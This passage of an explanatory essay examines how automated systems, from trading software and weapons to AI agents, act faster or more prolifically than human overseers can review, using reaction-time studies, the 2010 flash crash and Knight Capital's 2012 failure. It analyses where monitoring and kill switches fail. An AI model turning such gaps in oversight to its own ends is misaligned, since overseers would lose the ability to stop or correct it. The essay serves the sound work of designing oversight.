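# Automated systems that act faster than people can oversee them, and how to keep human review possible

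## How a machine comes to outrun its overseers

Most systems that automate human tasks still leave room for human oversight, meaning a person's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and change or stop it in time to matter. A thermostat needs very little oversight. A system that trades shares, fires at incoming missiles or cuts off parts of a computer network under attack needs much more, because its mistakes can lose money or kill people. A team of AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out many steps using tools) developing the next generation of AI also needs much more. In all four fields, engineers have built systems that act faster than anyone can follow or produce more work than anyone can read. Oversight can then fail even when staff are at their desks and the stop button works, because the harm happens before they can step in.

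Machines often come to outrun their overseers through an ordinary design choice, such as taking the pilot out of an aircraft. An aircraft with a pilot aboard needs a seat, breathable air and instruments that a person can read at a glance. It can turn only as hard as a human body can bear and fly only as long as the crew can stay awake. Without a pilot aboard, the designer can drop these constraints, which makes the aircraft lighter and lets it turn harder and stay up longer. If software also does the flying, no step has to last long enough for a person to take it in.

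Each of those limits had a drawback, but several also gave people a chance to step in. The pilot used the instrument panel to fly the aircraft and also to see when something was wrong. Waiting for the pilot's decision slowed the aircraft down, but it gave the pilot a chance to refuse. A designer who removes the panel and the pause to save weight and time also removes that chance, perhaps without intending to.

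A remote pilot on the ground brings back some of the limits, because that pilot also needs a display and time to think. The military has long expected to do without remote pilots too. *Mors Ex Machina* reports that in a 2009 plan, the US Air Force predicted that fully autonomous aircraft would be in service by 2047. The study compares this change to the earlier automation of financial markets.

### In, on and out of the loop

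An automated system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. Engineers call this cycle a loop and describe a person's role by its position relative to the loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can step in before the action is complete. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces this vocabulary to a 1965 study for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

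American weapons policy has a version of all three terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the definitions in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon has a human in the loop if it attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. It has a human on the loop if operators can monitor an attack and halt it. It has a human out of the loop if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets without further human help. The directive puts "fire and forget" missiles in the first class because an operator chooses the target, even though the missile then guides itself there.

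DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are unusable because their meaning shifts with how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, and on the loop if it means managing the speed. The Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly beside crewed fighters, with the human pilot "calling plays" for them, and people disagree about whether that pilot is in, on or out of the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli would drop the loop terms and ask for "meaningful human control" instead. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, similarly warns that many people who use the loop terms never say which loop they mean.

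His replacement, meaningful human control, is no more precise. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it has no universally accepted definition. One definition they cite is useful because it accounts for time. Under that definition, people have control when they can make informed choices in enough time to influence the system. The loop terms also depend on time, and they work well enough once the speaker has named a particular action and said how long it takes. A supervisor who needs three seconds to respond is on the loop of a system whose actions take a minute. With the same screen and button, that supervisor is out of the loop of a system whose actions take a tenth of a second, regardless of how the manual describes the role.

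Some automated systems are useful because they act without waiting for human approval. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* notes that a car's airbag control unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. But an airbag does one thing, once, on a signal that engineers can test in advance. The difficult cases are systems that keep acting, in conditions their designers did not foresee, while people are still working out what is happening.

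### Too fast to stop, too many to read

People can fall behind a machine in two ways, which require different calculations. The machine can finish an action, or a series of actions, before they can respond. It can also produce more actions than they can review, however long each one takes.

When speed is the problem, the response delay matters most. This is the time people need to notice a fault, decide what to do, and make the action take effect. The exposure is the harm that builds up during that delay.

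*Exposure = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)*

Suppose a faulty program sends 50 wrong payments a second. The staff take one minute to notice, two minutes to agree on what is wrong and 20 seconds to shut the program down. In those 200 seconds, it sends 10,000 wrong payments. A kill switch, which lets a person stop a system at once, might cut the last step to one second and would prevent 950 of them. An alarm that halved the time to notice would prevent 1,500. A better switch helps only a little if people spend most of the delay working out what is happening, as staff at the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012.

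This formula assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate. Some faults feed on themselves: each computer that a worm infects goes on to infect others, and a falling price can set off more selling. If a fault doubles in size every *d* seconds, then during a delay of *L* seconds it grows by this factor:

*Growth = 2^(L/d)*

If people take one minute to respond, a fault that doubles every ten seconds grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every five seconds grows 4,096-fold. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, and so does doubling the delay, so a team that is a little slow against a steady fault can be far too slow against a spreading one. A fault that starts by doing one unit of harm a second and doubles every ten seconds does about 909 units of harm in its first minute, compared with 60 for a steady fault. To keep growth below tenfold, people have to respond within about 3.3 doubling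 times, or 33 seconds for a fault that doubles every ten seconds. Real faults level off as they run out of computers to infect or money to lose, but people need to respond before that happens.

Where volume is the problem, the measure is the review share, the fraction of a system's actions or outputs that people can examine properly.

*Review share = reviewing capacity ÷ output*

If a system performs 1,000 actions an hour and one in 500 is harmful, it produces two harmful actions an hour. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each action can check 20 an hour, or 2 per cent. If the reviewer picks actions at random, they will see an average of one harmful action every 25 hours, while the system produces 50 of them in that time. About 49 of every 50 harmful actions therefore pass, even if the reviewer recognises every one they see. If they recognise only half, 99 in 100 pass.

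If the output grows tenfold while the reviewer stays the same, the reviewer still reads 20 actions an hour, still finds one bad one every 25 hours, and has no reason to think anything has changed. But the number of harmful actions that pass has gone up about tenfold. The number of faults that reviewers catch is therefore a poor measure of oversight unless it is compared with the total output.

Random review can show roughly how often a system goes wrong, but it catches few of the harmful actions. After 250 hours, the reviewer has read 5,000 actions and found about ten harmful ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of the rate, which may justify switching the system off or repairing it, but about 490 other harmful actions have gone through in the meantime. Choosing what to read can help the reviewer catch more. If a filter could pick out a set of actions in which one in 50 was harmful,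 the same reviewer would catch a fifth of all the harmful actions, though somebody would also have to check the filter, since it is another automated system.

Adding reviewers helps with volume but hardly helps with speed. Fifty reviewers could read everything in the example above. If the same number watched the faulty payment program, they might notice the fault a little sooner, but they would not think or act fifty times faster. At a thousand actions a second, adding staff becomes impractical even for handling volume, because reading every action at three minutes each would take 180,000 reviewers working at once.

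### How quick people are

Pressing a button on a signal is the fastest thing a person can do for an automated system. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured how quickly 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand clicked a mouse when a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The mean time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the lag of the screen and the mouse. Detecting the bull's eye took about 131 milliseconds and the finger movement took the rest. Mean times rose by about half a millisecond per year of age.

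That is a low minimum, because the volunteers knew what was coming and had only one possible response, with a finger already on the button. Choosing between responses takes much longer. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task* reports two large studies of a four-choice version of the task, with a mean of 556 milliseconds in one group (mean age 48) and 728 in the other (mean age 56). The gap is too big for age to explain, and differences in computer equipment may account for part of it. Neither figure is precise, but in both studies even a choice among four known buttons took more than half a second on average.

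A fault that doubled every ten milliseconds could grow about nine million-fold in the time a person takes to react to a simple signal. A person pressing a button would be too slow to contain a fault like that.

Driving research comes closer to real oversight because it studies people who have to take over from a machine mid-task. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may watch a film, but must take the wheel when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes. It defines takeover time as the interval from the car's signal to the driver's first conscious steering or braking, so merely returning the hands to the wheel does not count. One earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual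 studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from another analysis, which drew on 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers.

Because takeover times vary so widely, the average is a poor guide for a designer. The times are skewed to the right, with most drivers near the fast end and a sizeable minority needing far longer. A car that allows the average time gives that minority too little. Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that affect the delay, including what the driver was doing beforehand and how urgent the situation is, and conclude that no single fixed allowance can suit everyone.

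Drivers also need time to regain control after they first move the wheel. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes a 2022 experiment with 540 recorded takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to answer the request by pressing a button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. In the slowest case, regaining control took 21.2 seconds. An overseer who responds after three seconds may therefore be effective only after seven, by which time a fault that doubles every second has grown about 130-fold, up from about ninefold at the first response.

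Some cars on the road give drivers much less time than that. In 2025 tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, researchers drove two real vehicles into situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. One car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both drivers were nominally on the loop, but their warnings gave them about a fifth of the 2.72-second average, or less.

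More warning brings better decisions up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* collects results from several groups. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning, but most safely and with least strain when they had seven. They understood the situation around them best with 16 to 30 seconds. A system that allows time only for the fastest reaction therefore gives drivers too little time to make a well-informed decision. Liang and colleagues found that results get worse again when the warning is much longer than drivers need, partly because drivers become less alert and partly because they may take an early request to take over for a false alarm.

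All these figures come from people who had a signal to respond to. An overseer on the loop often has none and must spot the fault unaided, after hours of watching a system that is nearly always right. Attention declines during such a watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Liang and colleagues name prolonged passive monitoring as a source of fatigue, which they distinguish from sleepiness because a driver can be wide awake and still lack the mental resources to work out what is happening. Lapses begin well before fatigue does. In the Rotorua test, which lasted about four minutes and only required people to click at a bright target, they missed 2.9 per cent of the targets, and the youngest group missed 6.1 per cent. The test took place under almost ideal conditions and doesn't show how fast attention fades over a shift, but someone watching a quiet console all night is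 unlikely to miss a smaller share. Operators who seldom take control also lose the skill to do it, which lengthens the delay further.

### From Wiener's warning to Sandberg's gaps

Norbert Wiener made the case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), before most of these systems existed. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Some of his ideas came from wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to The Conversation's *Killer robots already exist and they've been here a very long time*, that work led him and his colleague Julian Bigelow to the feedback loop, in which the error in one prediction is used to correct the next.

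In 1960, Wiener argued that a machine may finish its task before people understand it. He was disputing the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build. But if that takes longer than the machine's task, their criticism, though possible in theory, comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall.

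He also saw that a working switch is not enough. Some patients with ataxia, a disorder of coordination, have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. In the same way, Wiener wrote, if a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This delay is the time to notice in the exposure formula. In his best example, the machine runs slowly enough for anyone to watch, but its owner is slow to learn about his market. The owner of an automated bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

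Wiener had an early example of machines outperforming their makers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, programs that learned checkers could beat the people who had written them, with tactics those people had not foreseen. He argued that when a machine learns, its designer no longer understands how it reaches its conclusions, at the time when someone might still intervene. He had no measurements of human delay, and his other cases are thought experiments and fables.

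Wiener proposed two remedies. Understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance. Failing that, anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. The second remedy moves human judgement to before the action, when there is still time for it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a modern successor, advance directives for autonomous weapons. Accountable people would choose the permitted actions beforehand, with expert advice and no deadline, so that they remain responsible even when the fighting moves too fast to supervise. But such instructions cover only what people foresee, a weakness Wiener had already identified. He warned that a machine trained on war games will pursue victory as the rules of the game define it, and if those rules differ from what the country wants, it may win on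 points at the cost of national survival.

Forty years after Wiener, military writers expected the mismatch to arrive soon. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued in a US Army journal that war was leaving "human space", the part of a battlefield that human senses can take in. He expected weapons to become too fast and too numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for them to follow. He could point to a goal set by a US Senate committee in 2000 that a third of deep-strike aircraft should fly without crews within ten years.

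This prediction was wrong about the timing. A quarter of a century later, the Congressional Research Service describes weapons that choose and attack their own targets as not yet in widespread development. The prediction has held up better as an account of the pressure on commanders. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North American airspace, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that it could decide at "the speed of relevance", as DiNapoli recounts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same pressure as self-reinforcing. AI speeds up combat, faster combat makes AI more necessary, and commanders may eventually have to hand over decisions because they can no longer assess the battlefield in time. That outcome is a forecast, but O'Shaughnessy's testimony shows that at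 least one senior commander has asked for the first step towards it.

In 2018, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, gave the argument its most general form, extending it well beyond weapons. He distinguishes two gaps in speed that open as computing gets faster. The "cybernetic gap" is between a process and whatever controls it, and the "ethical gap" is between computation and the human world, where people have to decide what the process should aim for.

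The cybernetic gap rests on ordinary control theory. Someone who steers a boat by where it was pointing some moments ago will turn too far, correct too late and swing from side to side. A controller with a long delay has the same problem because it acts on old data. Up to a certain delay it is only clumsy, but beyond that it can no longer track the process it is meant to control. Sandberg notes that it can then suddenly become "worse than useless", since its corrections may arrive when they do harm. The delay matters only relative to the speed of the process, so making both the process and the controller ten times faster changes nothing. Human oversight gets into difficulty because computers have sped up while people still react at the same speed.

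Sandberg expects people to lose control in other ways besides reacting too slowly. Every part of a system can work properly while the whole goes wrong, because the parts affect one another faster than anyone can trace. The parts may also fail to coordinate when the situation requires them to act together. Someone supervising a single component would miss both problems, however quickly they could react.

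There are good reasons to doubt that the gap is inevitable. Signals already travel at close to the speed of light, motors and valves are slow, and no decision can sensibly come before the information it depends on, so much of the physical world will continue at a pace people can manage. Governments can also impose speed limits, and fast automation often improves control. Japan's earthquake warning system, for example, stops trains before the shock wave reaches them, which no human dispatcher could do reliably. Sandberg compares the problem to that of an empire whose capital is too far away to put down a revolt in time, and which therefore gives power to local governors. An automatic safeguard plays the governor's role. It can close the cybernetic gap, but only for the quantity its designers chose to monitor. The ethical gap remains because people still need time to work out whether that was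 the right quantity.

Competition makes both gaps harder to close. An exchange moves only as fast as its slowest participant, so keeping a person in the process slows it down. Sandberg describes drone pilots who slow the system down and take the blame both for its poor performance and for morally questionable actions they had too little time to consider. Where the fastest competitor takes most of the reward, firms may find it rational to buy more speed than is efficient, just to stay in business. Sandberg's main example is the stock market, where delays shrank from seconds at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010.

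## Two trading failures: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

On the old trading floors, brokers shouted and signalled prices to one another, and a trade took as long as two people needed to agree on it. Electronic exchanges replaced the floor with an order book, a computer's list of every standing offer to buy or sell, and software that matches the best buyer to the best seller. When several offers have the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest first, so a trader who arrives a microsecond (a millionth of a second) sooner can win the whole trade. If a share rises on one exchange, the first program to reach another exchange can buy there at the old price, and the next program is too late. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes a $300 million transatlantic cable built to save five milliseconds and a $250 million exchange system that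 answers orders in under 90 microseconds. High-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds or less, grew out of this competition for speed. By 2019 algorithms handled 92 per cent of US share volume, according to figures cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025).

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. By 2 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 1.5 per cent. In testimony the following week, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, mentioned worries about Greece's finances and the British election.

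At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The final report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, focused on this order. It came out that September and is listed on the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The fund used a program set to keep selling at 9 per cent of the volume the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size by the same fund, with people entering some of the orders by hand, had taken more than five hours.

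The fund's program was flawed because it treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling too, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Regulators called this "hot potato" trading. It raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Meanwhile, other buyers were leaving. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

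Then the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, on the sale of just 1,100 contracts. That fall triggered a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. According to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, trading in the E-mini stopped for five seconds, reopened at 1056.75 points and climbed to 1097 within three minutes, a gain of nearly 4 per cent.

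The exchange's rule was meant for chain reactions of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another. If the exchange's software detects a chain that would carry the price outside a set range, it holds the market in what IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry, calls a "reserve" state. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through. CME Group (2010) later described the aim as softening "transitory liquidity gaps", which are brief shortages of orders on one side of the market.

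The five-second pause may have caused some or all of the recovery. The E-mini hit its low for the day exactly when the pause began, and the fund's program went on selling for several minutes as the price rose, so the end of its large order does not explain the rebound. But we cannot tell from one episode what would have happened without the pause, and bargain hunters might have come back anyway. Nobody found out what was wrong during the pause. Five seconds is enough for a program, or a trader already at the screen, to place an order at an attractive price, but drivers in the takeover experiments needed about seven seconds just to regain control of a car.

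The pause covered only the futures market. The worst disruption in individual shares came afterwards, partly because of trading firms' own safeguards. Many firms had set their software to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before going on. According to the regulators' report, staff then had to consider whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and how much loss the firm could bear. Some firms resumed with smaller or more cautious offers, and some withdrew altogether. Each firm acted sensibly, but sell orders kept arriving while the buyers were deciding. Unlike the futures exchange's pause, which stopped everyone at once, each firm's pause left the rest of the market with fewer firms to trade with.

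Some sell orders then moved down the order book until they reached "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers post far from the real price because they must quote something. Shares in some large companies traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at least 60 per cent away from prices minutes earlier. The Dow fell to almost 9 per cent below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. Human review of the trades came only after the market had closed, when exchanges cancelled the most extreme ones.

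### Arguments over the cause

*The Flash Crash* concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although, as Golub and colleagues note, it also found that their response to the selling made the swings worse. The study used the futures exchange's audit trail, which identifies the account behind each trade, to compare 6 May with the three days before it. High-frequency traders behaved the same way on all four days, holding little and trading a lot. On 6 May, however, long-term sellers briefly far outnumbered long-term buyers, and other traders bought the excess only at a steep discount. Many people blamed the high-frequency traders at the time. In a survey that June, more than 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to the day's volatility.

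That result poses a harder problem for an overseer than a rogue program would have, because a supervisor watching any one of these firms would have seen its software doing what it did every day. The case fits well with Sandberg's worry about systems that fail as a whole even though every part works.

Nanex, a market data company, disputed the official account more directly. It blamed bursts of quotes that overloaded the market's data feeds, so that some traders were acting on stale prices. It also found that the mutual fund's program had posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to accept them, rather than selling to existing bids at lower and lower prices, and that most of its sales came after the market had hit bottom. The regulators' figures are consistent with that timing, since they counted only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts as sold before the low. The two sides disagree about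 how those earlier sales affected the market. Nanex's finding weakens the case against the fund but doesn't refute it, because offers that wait for buyers still add to the supply.

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 counts of fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, they accused him of using spoofing software, which places large orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply. He had placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year to spoofing and wire fraud, but that does not settle how much his orders contributed to the fall. Investigators needed nearly five years to bring the case, although most of the damage had occurred within minutes.

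*Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, a paper for the British government's Foresight project, argues that a human operator with a big enough stop button could have halted the selling in the 2010 crash, since it unfolded over minutes. Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the fund's sale and the low, long enough for somebody at the fund to switch the program off. But no one person could see the whole chain from the fund's program to the buyers' withdrawal, and for most of those minutes the crash looked like heavy selling on a bad day.

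### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure two years later was simpler, involving one firm and one fault. Its staff noticed something was wrong almost at once but could not stop it for 45 minutes. The New Jersey company handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The account below comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

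The fault began with unused code in Knight's order router, SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The code was a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved that counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm for seven years because no orders reached it.

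The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote software for it to replace Power Peg in the router. The programmers reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time over several days, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The installation resembled a staged rollout, in which engineers release a change to a small part of a system and widen it only after checks, but nobody checked that every server had the new code.

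When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the flag and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no way to pass this to the router. Knight ended up making more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

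Over the 45 minutes, Knight averaged about 1,500 executions a second and lost just over $10 million a minute. Each customer order led to an average of nearly 19,000 executions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so other investors trading those shares got prices that a software fault had helped to set.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. Some orders for the new programme arrived early, for pre-market trading, and from about 8:01 the system sent automatic e-mails that identified the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm therefore had an accurate description of the problem for almost an hour and a half, while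 acting on it would have cost very little money. Reading one e-mail would have been enough for someone who knew what Power Peg was and why it should not be running at all.

Senior staff noticed a problem after the market opened. On PMON, Knight's main tool for watching risk, they could see unmatched trades piling up in an internal holding account called the "33 Account". But PMON showed only trades that had already happened. It sent no alerts and did not display the account's limit, so staff had to remember it. Under heavy trading, PMON fell behind and gave wrong figures. The 33 Account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not tell from its total where the shares were coming from.

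Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team therefore tried to diagnose the router while it kept trading, when they should have shut it off. In terms of the exposure formula, the ruinous delay was in the time to decide rather than the time to notice, and each extra minute cost the firm $10 million.

One of the staff's attempted repairs made things worse. They correctly suspected the new release but misjudged which servers were safe, so they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Such a rollback, or return to an earlier known state, is a sensible first move with most new software. But here the earlier state contained Power Peg. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, that flag activated the old function on those seven servers too.

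An automatic stop on new orders that did not wait for a diagnosis would have ended the episode almost immediately. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, counting purchases and short sales together, but nothing happened when the account passed it. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a stop tied to the limit would have taken effect in about 0.8 seconds. The true pace was surely uneven, and probably slower before the fault spread to the other servers, but even at a tenth of the average, the stop would have taken effect in eight seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions, and the same rate of loss on $2 million would be $140,000.

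Knight could easily have built such a stop, since one of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The SEC also pointed to an even simpler check that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders going into it. The router took in 212 orders and sent out millions, so even a non-expert could have seen from that comparison that something was wrong.

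Knight had also had a warning the previous autumn. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using data from a weekend disaster test after real trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could send bad orders. A US rule already required brokers to have automatic controls on their access to the market, and Knight's compliance staff had reviewed whether the firm complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. By then, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

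### Crashes that last less than 1.5 seconds

People had 45 minutes to intervene at Knight and about 13 in the flash crash, but many smaller disturbances in share prices are over before anyone could press a button. Nanex found these in its data while investigating the 2010 crash and named them mini flash crashes. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) then searched Nanex's data for them systematically, using price records from several exchanges from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row without rising and dropped by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike had to meet the same criteria for a price rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

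Golub and colleagues describe a typical mini flash crash. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares lost 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds, over 58 trades, and then immediately returned to their earlier price.

Counting fast events does not show that machines caused them, so Johnson and colleagues also examined how the sizes of the events were distributed. Events longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern common in ordinary price movements, in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The fit broke down as they included shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate. The researchers inferred that below this limit human traders drop out and the market enters an "all-machine phase" with different behaviour.

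They explained the difference with a model of crowding. Each trader in the model follows simple strategies based on the last *m* price movements, and the number of distinct strategies is 2^(m+1). What matters is how this compares with the number of traders, *N*:

*η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N*

With 100 traders who each look back nine steps, there are 1,024 strategies, η is about 10, and few traders share a strategy. If the same 100 look back only three steps, there are 16 strategies, η is 0.16, and crowds of traders make the same move at the same time. The argument is that very fast programs have to be simple, so they have short memories and fall into the crowded case. The typical price swing grows in proportion to *N* in the crowded case. It grows roughly with the square root of *N* in the uncrowded case, because many of the traders' moves cancel out. A hundredfold increase in traders would make swings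 a hundred times larger in the crowded case and about ten times larger in the uncrowded one.

The paper leaves room for other explanations and notes that telling them apart may require data on who made each trade. A University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), was less careful. Released when a journal version appeared in September 2013, it attributed the events to "ultrafast computer trading" and ruled out regulations and mistaken trades as causes. In it, Johnson described "predatory trading" by algorithmic mobs.

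Golub and colleagues had already found evidence for a more ordinary cause. They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and traced 68 per cent of them to intermarket sweep orders. US rules generally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader using sweep orders sends enough orders to take up those best prices everywhere, and may then sell on one exchange in a burst of trades at rapidly worsening prices, even if the next-best prices on other exchanges are better. Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were as common as crashes, whereas a rule about falling prices would produce only crashes. That argument does not rule out sweep orders, which can push prices up or down.

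A mini flash crash does not require many interacting algorithms if one large order can cause it. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, using 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. A single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5 per cent in 57 per cent of crashes and 60 per cent of spikes. In 40 to 45 per cent of cases, one order passed the full 0.8 per cent threshold. A person can send such an order. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they could not follow events as closely as Johnson's team, but the size of the largest single jump does not depend on precise timing.

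Johnson and colleagues found that the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial companies. They compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's body that precede a larger break, and suggested a hidden link to the banking crisis. Braun and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on a comparison of order books for Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, and Apple, which had nine. Goldman's book had many empty price levels and Apple's was densely filled, so the same order would move Goldman's price much further.

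More recent data suggest the same. Henrichs and colleagues followed 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day of speculative buying. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, a sign that offers were already thinning out. Events clustered just after the market's opening and closing times, when traders cancel many orders. The researchers conclude that it doesn't matter whether people or programs cancel the orders, since either can leave a gap in the order book that makes the price jump when the next order arrives. They did not have full order-book records, so this remains an inference, but it explains the timing of the events and which shares were affected better than the all-machine phase does.

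Johnson's team was therefore probably wrong about why most of these events happen. The objections don't affect the other half of their case, because people can't react in time to a price that collapses in a fraction of a second, whoever sent the order. The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average, less time than people need to choose among four known buttons. Prices also don't always bounce back. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but about 30 per cent had recovered less than a fifth of the move even after 100 trades.

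The best-known example involved shares in BATS, then the third-largest electronic exchange in the US. The shares first traded on 23 March 2012, at $15.25. Within 1.5 seconds, a series of sweep orders had taken the price down to $0.0002. BATS withdrew the shares from trading later that day.

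## How trading regained brakes, and what they can stop

By the time BATS withdrew its shares, US regulators were already preparing rules to stop such falls automatically. Finance is the main field where people added brakes after automating the work, so it shows how much control they can recover. Regulators and exchanges added halts, which give people time to think, and automatic limits, which work whether or not anyone is watching. They did not go back to approving each trade. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

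### Halts that give people time

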